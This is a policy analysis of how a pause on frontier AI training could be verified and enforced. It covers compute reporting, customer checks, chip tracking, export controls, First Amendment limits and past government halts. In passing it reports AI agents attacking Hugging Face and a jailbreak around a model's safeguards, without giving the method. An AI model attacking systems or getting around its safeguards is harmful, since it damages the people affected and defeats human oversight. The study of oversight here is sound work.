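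Inspectors would always miss small training runs. Shavit accepted this because he thought policing them would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which he considered unacceptable. As training methods improve, runs too small to detect can produce more capable systems. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this affects the search for hidden sites most. Tracking new chips and watching known data centres still work if the limit on run size is lowered, although they cost more.

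In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a long halt should cover algorithms and data as well as hardware, because progress in one can cancel out restrictions on another. Inspectors would then have to check what researchers were studying as well as what chips were computing. Algorithmic progress would have mattered much less during a six-month pause in 2023.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause that would depend less on catching cheats. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley. They would stop the production of chips that can train new models and replace them with "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training. The pause would last perhaps ten years. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop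 frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group concede that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on a single computer. But they expect that training a model significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips and months or years, and that the owner would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else.

The plan would not have worked for the six-month pause that FLI proposed. Chips already in use could still have been used for forbidden training until their owners phased them out, and the pause would have ended before the replacements arrived. To enforce the pause, governments would have needed to check the chips that companies already had.

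### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi puts the total at 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

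They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a request for an international framework capable of throttling AI development, which makes it sound more immediate than it was. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself.

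In 2023, FLI asked for an immediate, verifiable halt. Three years later, people who ran the laboratories' research were asking somebody to develop the means to verify one. Their opinion carries weight because they know what their companies record and how easily a rival could mislead an inspector. It is also convenient for them, since asking for new tools is less of a burden on a company than opening its logs to inspectors now. A week later, AI Frontiers countered that inspectors could do the job with existing technology.

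In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed measures including faster work on verification and legal protection for whistleblowers. They were unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks, but thought governments could not do it well without preparing first. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on AI companies to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify.

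The employees had a harder task in mind than enforcing FLI's six-month pause. They wanted to be able to slow all frontier AI development, across rival countries, at a time when AI systems might be designing their own successors. To check a temporary limit on a few companies' training runs in 2023, a government could have started with chip counts, company logs and a confidential reporting line for employees. It would have needed the companies' consent or the legal power to compel their cooperation.

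## Tracking chips and computing power by law

FLI's April 2023 brief had proposed a way to get governments this kind of information in its second recommendation, "Regulate organizations' access to computational power". Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before getting large amounts of AI computing power. Governments would monitor how data centres in their territory used it, and chip firmware would alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. Companies that sell high-performance computing parts in volume, or rent out large amounts of cloud computing, would have to identify their customers, as banks already do under know-your-customer rules meant to stop money laundering.

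The Future of Life Institute did not say who would receive each report, or what would happen to a company that refused to make one. Its third recommendation was for national AI agencies on a model by the economist Anton Korinek. Such an agency would set a threshold for oversight, require reports from developers and have the authority to act on the risks it found. With one in place, the procedure might have worked like this:

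| Step | Who reports what to the agency | Legal power needed | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The developer sends its assessment and its plan for reducing the risks | A statute that makes large amounts of compute conditional on the assessment | No supplier may provide the compute |
| Data-centre monitoring | The operator says how much compute it has and who is using large shares of it | Power to demand records and enter buildings | Fines, then a court order |
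| Firmware alerts | The chip sends a signal if it seems to be part of an unauthorised run | Power to set product standards for chips | The maker can't sell the chips, and an owner who disables the alerts gets an inspection |
| Customer checks | The seller says who is buying or renting large amounts, and for what | A duty on sellers, like the one on banks | The seller turns the customer away or faces a penalty itself |

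FLI made access to compute depend on completing the risk assessment but did not mention passing it. A developer could have reported severe risks, attached a plan for reducing them, and still received its chips. Brakel (2023), FLI's director of policy, closed this gap in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, written before the summit that November. The paper asked governments to map large concentrations of compute first, then require reports on large training runs, and finally license those runs. To get a license, developers would have to show that they had taken the required precautions.

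A check at the point of sale would also have come too late for the companies that FLI most wanted to stop, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had large clusters in place or nearly finished. To cover them, the rule would have had to apply to how they used the chips they already had, so monitoring data centres mattered more than checking chip sales.

FLI cited Yonadav Shavit's paper for the firmware step, but the chips proposed in that paper would only store records for inspectors, whereas FLI wanted chips that would send an alert.

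### Why compute

FLI chose compute because governments can monitor it more easily than data, talent or algorithms, the other inputs to an AI system. They can measure compute fairly easily, and only a few companies supply advanced chips. Data and algorithms are harder to track because anyone can copy or email them, unlike a physical chip, and talent is harder because researchers can change jobs.

*Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022) set out the monitoring scheme that FLI drew on. It was written as evidence for a British government review of the country's computing needs. Jess Whittlestone was at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Two of her four co-authors, Jack Clark and Jared Mueller, were at Anthropic, so employees of a company that the pause would have bound had already advised a government to monitor training.

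*Future of compute review* proposes a "tiered" system, in which the government's scrutiny depends on how much compute a developer uses. The system is meant to let the government see where potentially high-risk development is happening and influence it.

The UK's compute review appeared in 2023 without a plan for tiered oversight of computing power. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called this a missed opportunity and outlined possible tiers. Researchers who wanted more time on a public supercomputer would have to show that they would use it responsibly or submit to outside review. Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. Cloud providers would check their largest AI customers, possibly against blacklists. The first step could be a voluntary reporting pilot with a few companies,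 a much weaker measure than a moratorium.

### Reporting training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 came closest to FLI's monitoring step. A developer above the order's compute threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about any training under way or planned, how it was protecting the model from theft, and the model's safety test results, but did not need permission to train. Anyone who acquired or had a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Companies had 90 days to start reporting. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison under the Act.

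The order covered only clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 320,000 A100s or 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 25,000 A100s, enough for a GPT-4-scale run in 90 days, has about 8% of that capacity. The government would have needed a much lower threshold to enforce a pause at GPT-4's level.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make the reporting duty quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and by late 2026 no comparable federal duty had replaced it.

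Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to record the compute and time they used for training, and to give the record to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, or after learning that the model will meet it. Developers book their chips in advance, so this notice can arrive before the training run ends. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

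However, the Act binds only developers that supply models in Europe, and they may keep training while the Commission reads the notice. Officials would need another rule to learn about a run in time to stop it.

### Identifying customers

American know-your-customer rules for cloud computing began as a measure against hackers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, traces them to an executive order of 19 January 2021 on cybercriminals' use of rented servers. The department did not propose a rule until 29 January 2024. The proposed rule also implemented parts of Biden's order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

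American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that they would also have had to report any deal they knew of with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the Secretary of Commerce could then have banned customers from certain countries or set conditions for them.

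The Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud providers covered only foreign customers, so Microsoft would have had to report a Chinese company's training run but not OpenAI's. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

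The US government reached some of the same customers through export controls instead. FLI had pointed out two gaps in the October 2022 controls. The controls required licences only for exports to certain destinations, so officials could not use them to see whether someone was assembling equipment for a large training run inside the United States. Chinese companies had also got around the controls by renting compute from cloud providers.

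The renting continued for years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that in October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, without saying whether the ban covered renting out their computing power. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips and used them to serve Chinese customers.

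BIS addressed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. At 35% utilisation, a customer with that many chips would need about two and a half years to match Epoch's figure for GPT-4. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share workloads, to make it harder to split a training run among them.

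Under the rule, a government can also enforce customer checks without sending inspectors. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that the chip supplier has to ask whether the data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. If the data centre won't answer, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule to mean that the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, a data centre that keeps its customers secret risks losing its supply of chips.

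The same rule created something like a partial chip register. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless the recipient belongs to an American company. According to the National Law Review, suppliers of these exempt shipments must report each month who received the chips, where they went, how many there were and how powerful they were.

BIS may lack the authority to regulate remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had supported a bill that would give it this power, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress had not passed it. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already barred the practice, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues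 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable". Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

### Locating chips

The most prominent American bill on chip location, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose among several methods, including location signals from the chip and "periodic" inspections at the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, rightly argues that inspections should be random, since an owner who knows the date can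 move the chips beforehand.

Chipmakers disputed that the technology was ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's own staff had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But his account became much easier to believe 18 days after his interview, when Nvidia announced that it would require foreign customers that rent out AI chips to install software that can track the chips' location for US government audits.

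In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, with provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. A separate bill would pay whistleblowers who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the fines collected. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that this bill is going to the House.

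Even if all these bills pass, the Chip Security Act will cover only chips abroad, but most of the training runs FLI wanted to stop would have taken place in America. The bill also deals only with where chips are. No government requires the firmware alerts that FLI wanted for monitoring how chips are used.

### What could have been in force by September 2023

A reporting duty was the easiest measure to introduce quickly. The Defense Production Act already existed, and if Biden had signed his order on 22 March 2023, the date on FLI's letter, the first reports would have been due by 20 June. The White House would have had to draft the order in advance, with lower thresholds. The government would then have had a list of large clusters and the training runs their owners disclosed. A developer could have lied, but knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, whereas breaking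 a voluntary pause would have damaged only its reputation.

Customer checks could have been partly ready. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) notes that some of the October 2022 controls took effect on the day BIS released them. BIS could have acted as quickly against foreign customers if it had been willing to claim the authority over rented compute that it claimed in 2026. The ordinary route would have been far too slow, since the cloud rule took three years to be proposed. For domestic customers, officials could have learned a lot by asking Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rented out more than half of the West's cloud computing, who their largest AI customers were.

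A requirement that developers assess risks before getting chips would almost certainly not have been ready by the deadline. Congress would have had to pass a statute, and someone would have had to define an adequate assessment. Such a requirement still doesn't exist, though the EU does require developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but not as a condition of getting chips. Firmware alerts could not have been ready either, because the chips already in use lacked the necessary features.

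### Objections

Customer records can reveal what people are working on, and hackers might learn to control chips that report to a government. Reporting duties and customer checks pose little privacy problem if the threshold is high, because no private individual rents thousands of AI chips. The agency also needs to know only who is using the chips and how many, and doesn't need to see the data. Firmware alerts are harder to defend because manufacturers would have to install them before knowing who would buy the chips, so the alerts would affect many owners who never came near the threshold.

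Companies have more reason to worry about trade secrets. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, so a rule requiring Google to ask what Anthropic was training would give it a legal pretext to inquire into a competitor's work. Google already knows how much computing power Anthropic uses because it bills for it. The developer could therefore report the purpose directly to the agency, and the cloud provider would only have to confirm the quantity. The AI Act binds the Commission to confidentiality, and American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but neither protects against a hacker who breaks into the agency.

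Whittlestone and colleagues anticipated the objection about cost, arguing that customer checks would not burden providers much because they would apply to only "a handful of customers". This is plausible for training runs at GPT-4's level, but it does not hold for the November 2026 rule, which requires data centres and their suppliers to trace who ultimately owns each customer. WilmerHale calls the rule's threshold "notably low", at less than half of what a Biden-era rule would have let companies export without a licence.

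A government that controls access to compute can decide who gets to build powerful AI, and the largest companies can most easily afford the cost of compliance. The 2022 submission to the British review partly addressed this by proposing more computing power for universities alongside its monitoring scheme. FLI also worried about concentrated power, but in the hands of "unelected corporations". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What would a compute monitoring plan look like* asked supporters to consider how differently parts of a government might use such a system, and thought regulators had the advantage of clearly defined remits.

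In the United States, the most developed part of the system belongs to an export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), rather than a safety regulator. BIS said its rule on remote access, which is meant to keep computing power from China and other rivals, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Officials can now demand to know who is renting 750 chips in Malaysia, but no equivalent rule covers a company using 100,000 chips in Texas.

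## Imposing a moratorium by government order

FLI's letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause, but it did not say which government should impose one or under what law. Even if officials had received a report on every large training run, they would have needed legal power to stop one. Villasenor wrote in his Brookings commentary that no federal or state body in the United States had clear authority to order a moratorium, and that one "would immediately be challenged in court".

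### American powers in 2023

American agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. An agency that halted frontier AI training under a general-purpose statute would probably have had to show that it had such authorisation.

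The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, received the first formal request to act. On 30 March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research group, filed a complaint asking the agency to investigate OpenAI and block further commercial releases of GPT-4. The group called the model biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. Its president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed FLI's letter.

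Even if the FTC had granted the whole request, OpenAI could have kept training models. The agency can call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A model still in training has no customers, so the FTC would have had to argue that its eventual release was likely to injure consumers. Villasenor also found it ironic to ask an agency that protects competition to make competitors stop and restart at the same time.

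The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023 but didn't halt anything. It has sometimes gone further against other companies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete algorithms developed with customers' photos because the company had misled those customers about facial recognition. That remedy applies only after a model has been trained, and only because of how the developer got the data.

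The FTC would have been better placed to enforce a voluntary pause than to order one. It treats a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving its customers, and it could have tried the same argument against a laboratory that announced a pause and secretly kept training.

Emergency economic powers were less suited to enforcing a pause. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but the threat must come wholly or largely from outside the country. A president might have used the Act against a Chinese company renting American servers, but hardly against an American company training a model at home. The Act also bars controls on "informational materials", a limit that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a serious obstacle to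 using it against AI models.

Biden based his reporting rule on the president's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act. The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. In April 2020 the government used this power to hold back exports of masks and gloves that American hospitals needed. Biden could have tried to allocate advanced chips in the same way, if he found them scarce and essential to defence. But he would have had to allocate them to some purpose. An order that only kept chips from being used for training would have been a ban, imposed under a law meant for securing supplies.

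A president acting without any statute would have had an even weaker legal position. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months. A six-month moratorium that rested on presidential authority alone might not have lasted three months.

Villasenor accepts that Congress has broad authority over interstate commerce but notes that this authority has limits. Those limits probably would not have prevented Congress from imposing a moratorium, since AI laboratories buy chips from other states and countries and sell their models nationwide. The Supreme Court has even let Congress ban marijuana grown at home for personal use, because of its effect on the national market.

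Imposing a moratorium quickly would have been harder. Congress can move fast when it wants to, as it did in 2024 with the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a U.S. ban. President Biden signed the law seven weeks after its introduction, and it gave the owner about nine months to comply. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. Even a valid moratorium statute would therefore have depended on a president willing to enforce it.

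Villasenor was therefore right that no agency had clear authority in 2023, but a new statute could have supplied it.

### Whether training a model is protected speech

A statute would still have had to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects both speaking and receiving information. Villasenor thought there was "a good (though untested) argument" that a company with a lawfully acquired dataset has a right to train a large model on it.

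The outcome would depend largely on which test a court applied:

| How the court sees the ban | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| It regulates speech itself | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law (strict scrutiny) |
| It regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and no greater restriction than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
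| It doesn't affect protected speech | A rational reason for the law |

Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* considers a nearly identical case, a government cap on the size of AI models, and cites FLI's letter to show that the idea isn't far-fetched. Defenders of a cap could say that it limits computation and affects artists and writers only incidentally. Opponents could reply that generative AI mainly produces text, images, music and video, so limiting its computation limits expression. The article notes that a city may cap the volume of outdoor music in general but not of one genre. A compute threshold looks more like the general cap, because it applies regardless of what the model is trained to write about.

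Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that laws targeting the size or development of language models should face strict scrutiny, the strictest test, just as a law on the resolution of images would. He notes that a model's weights are a statistical representation of a large body of speech, and that people choose what goes into that body and how much each part counts. The Supreme Court protects such editorial choices, and said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the protection can cover huge compilations of other people's speech. Paradis adds that a law can survive strict scrutiny when national security is at stake.

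In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights are mainly instructions for a machine. He reviews the cases behind the slogan "code is speech". In the 1990s a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, won the right to publish an encryption program because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion and the government settled, but other judges adopted its reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. Nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code. Rozenshtein also quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that padlocks aren't speech, even though handing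 someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works.

Both were writing about wider controls than FLI's pause. The pause would have been easier to defend, because existing models would have stayed on sale and researchers could still have published papers and source code. Paradis's point about editorial choice applies to training, but a developer could have expressed the same choices in a model below the threshold. Intermediate scrutiny therefore seems the most likely test. The government would have had difficulty showing that the halt was no greater than necessary, because in spring 2023 the evidence about models beyond GPT-4 consisted mostly of forecasts.

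Other scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that the outputs of generative AI are nobody's protected speech, and that if they were, the best safety laws would struggle in court. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite view and compares worries about chatbots to earlier panics over new media. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* comes from scholars who disagree about the merits of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but agree that the First Amendment case against it is "quite weak". However, that bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models, rather than a ban on training them.

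With a six-month moratorium, the courts' speed might have mattered as much as their final ruling. xAI has challenged a milder California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. LawAI reports that the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win but left the law in force while the case continued. If a court had treated a moratorium the same way, the six months could have ended before the judgment. Another judge might have suspended the moratorium at once, reasoning that a company could never recover six months of lost training.

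### Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded Landing AI, called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). He said there was no realistic way to implement it unless governments enforced it. He also thought that letting governments pause "emerging technologies they don't understand" would be anti-competitive, bad for innovation and a terrible precedent.

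FLI had partly accepted the practical point by making a government moratorium its fallback. On precedent, the letter said that society had already paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, including human cloning, altering inherited human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics. It also argued that decisions about powerful AI should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", so its supporters would have seen letting a few companies decide as the worse precedent.

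FLI's examples show that a halt is possible, but they don't closely resemble the one it wanted. The US government restricted human cloning and gain-of-function research mainly by refusing to fund them, and neither was the main business of a large private industry. A ban on training would have gone further, and Ng was right that it would have set a precedent.

His argument about ignorance is less persuasive. OpenAI could only partly predict what its own models could do, and governments regularly delay drugs and aircraft until their makers show they are safe. His competition argument is stronger, because a halt at GPT-4's level would have protected OpenAI's lead.

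The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* argued that governments already had enough tools, including civil rights law, consumer protection and the power to recall defective products. These tools are useful against a biased hiring system or a dangerous product, but they generally apply only once someone is selling or using it, and FLI wanted to intervene earlier.

### Three halts that governments imposed

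Governments have stopped AI services and dangerous research before, using powers written for other purposes.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Gain-of-function research in the US | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March to April 2023 | October 2014 to December 2017 | June 2026 |
| Legal power | European data protection law | Control over federal grants | Export control regulations |
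| Speed | About a day | Immediate for new grants | A few hours |
| What stopped | Use in Italy | Federal funding | Access for all customers |
| Length | Four weeks | Just over three years | 18 days |
| How it ended | OpenAI changed the service | The government adopted a review procedure | Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order on 30 March 2023, while FLI's letter was still in the headlines. It used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national regulators restrict a company's use of personal data. The Garante found that OpenAI had no evident legal basis for collecting Italians' data to train its models, did not tell people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. The Garante later set out conditions, and on 28 April OpenAI restored the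 service with clearer privacy notices, a form people could use to object to their data being used in training, and an age check.

OpenAI could continue training throughout, as long as it didn't process Italians' data. Ireland's regulator came closer to restricting training in August 2024, when it went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, xAI's model, and X agreed to suspend the practice. But data protection law can take only some data out of a training run, so a developer that can do without that data can continue.

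The gain-of-function research that concerned the American government makes viruses more dangerous or more contagious so that scientists can study them. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists with existing or private funding to pause voluntarily. The government needed no new law because it was deciding how to spend its own money. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later made exceptions for ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals before funding them.

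That power would have had almost no effect on the laboratories FLI had in mind, which relied on private investors. The length of the pause is more instructive, because FLI hoped to have safety protocols for frontier AI in six months. The government had set no end date for its pause, and officials took more than three years to agree on a review procedure for a few dozen projects at most.

The Fable case came closest to a moratorium, because the government acted against a leading laboratory's newest models on national security grounds. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein explains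 in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

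The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that the department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered almost all foreigners everywhere.

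Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible, though he doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Harvard Law Review was more sceptical. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" it. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights or source code. The government could argue that a rival might copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. But giving a foreigner in the United States a machine-readable program doesn't count as a release under the regulations, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

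When lawmakers questioned the decision, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said it was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and that another part of the Commerce Department carries out such assessments, according to S&P Global. One customer sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had first agreed to look for and address security risks. About 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure had regained access to Mythos a few days before the controls were lifted.

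Anthropic obeyed an order that it considered mistaken and whose legal basis was doubtful. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply even without an order. Gold reports that the White House only asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI did so while objecting that this should not become the long-term default. In practice, a letter and a threat from the president in 2023 might have achieved more than Villasenor's legal analysis suggests.

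None of this stopped training, but Rozenshtein points out that an export control on a model's weights would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The law behind the Fable order dates from 2018, so in 2023 the Commerce Department could have tried to bar these employees from working on any model larger than GPT-4. This would have slowed laboratories that recruit worldwide considerably, but a team of citizens and permanent residents could have continued training.

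### The powers that exist now

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had powers under the AI Act that are specific to general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk across the EU, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refused could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if that turnover were €20 billion, or €600 million, which is several times what Altman said GPT-4 cost to train.

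The Act also has a procedure that resembles FLI's proposal for a voluntary pause with government action as a fallback. Before ordering a measure, the Commission can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding.

The EU AI Act generally excludes research and development on a model before it goes on the market. The European Commission can keep a finished model out of Europe, which makes training it less profitable, but it has no express power to order a developer in California to stop a training run.

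No American statute expressly allows the government to stop a training run. Officials would have to stretch export controls, the Defense Production Act or consumer protection law to cover one, with the problems already described. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get permission to train.

Some members of Congress want to change this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, provided it comes from a transparent and fair statutory process. However, its statement refers to deployment, so a law based on it might still not restrict training.

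### Stopping construction instead

Other legislators have sought to restrict the data centres where AI systems are trained. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, would ban the construction of more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports. Sanders also told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development and threatened action in the Senate if they refused. Legislators in several states, including New York and Maine, have proposed moratoriums on new data centres, largely over concerns about electricity prices, water and land.

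A construction ban would be much easier to enforce than a training ban. Large data centres need permits and grid connections, and inspectors can see whether a building is going up without knowing what its chips will compute. Local authorities can already refuse permission.

A ban on new data centres would have done little to enforce FLI's six-month pause. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, and in 2023 the leading laboratories already had, or would soon have, enough chips for a training run of GPT-4's size. A ban today would leave them with far more chips. Over several years, a ban would limit how fast the largest runs could grow, but developers could still improve their methods and divert chips from serving customers to training.

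The Free Beacon mainly objects that the bill amounts to unilateral disarmament, since companies abroad could overtake American ones. The proposed export restrictions might slow some of those companies, but others would find chips elsewhere.

### Enforcing a halt abroad

As Villasenor pointed out, a moratorium in the United States has no force in other countries, and every other American measure has the same limit. The government can still influence foreign training by restricting the supply of chips, but this can't stop a laboratory that already has enough of them.

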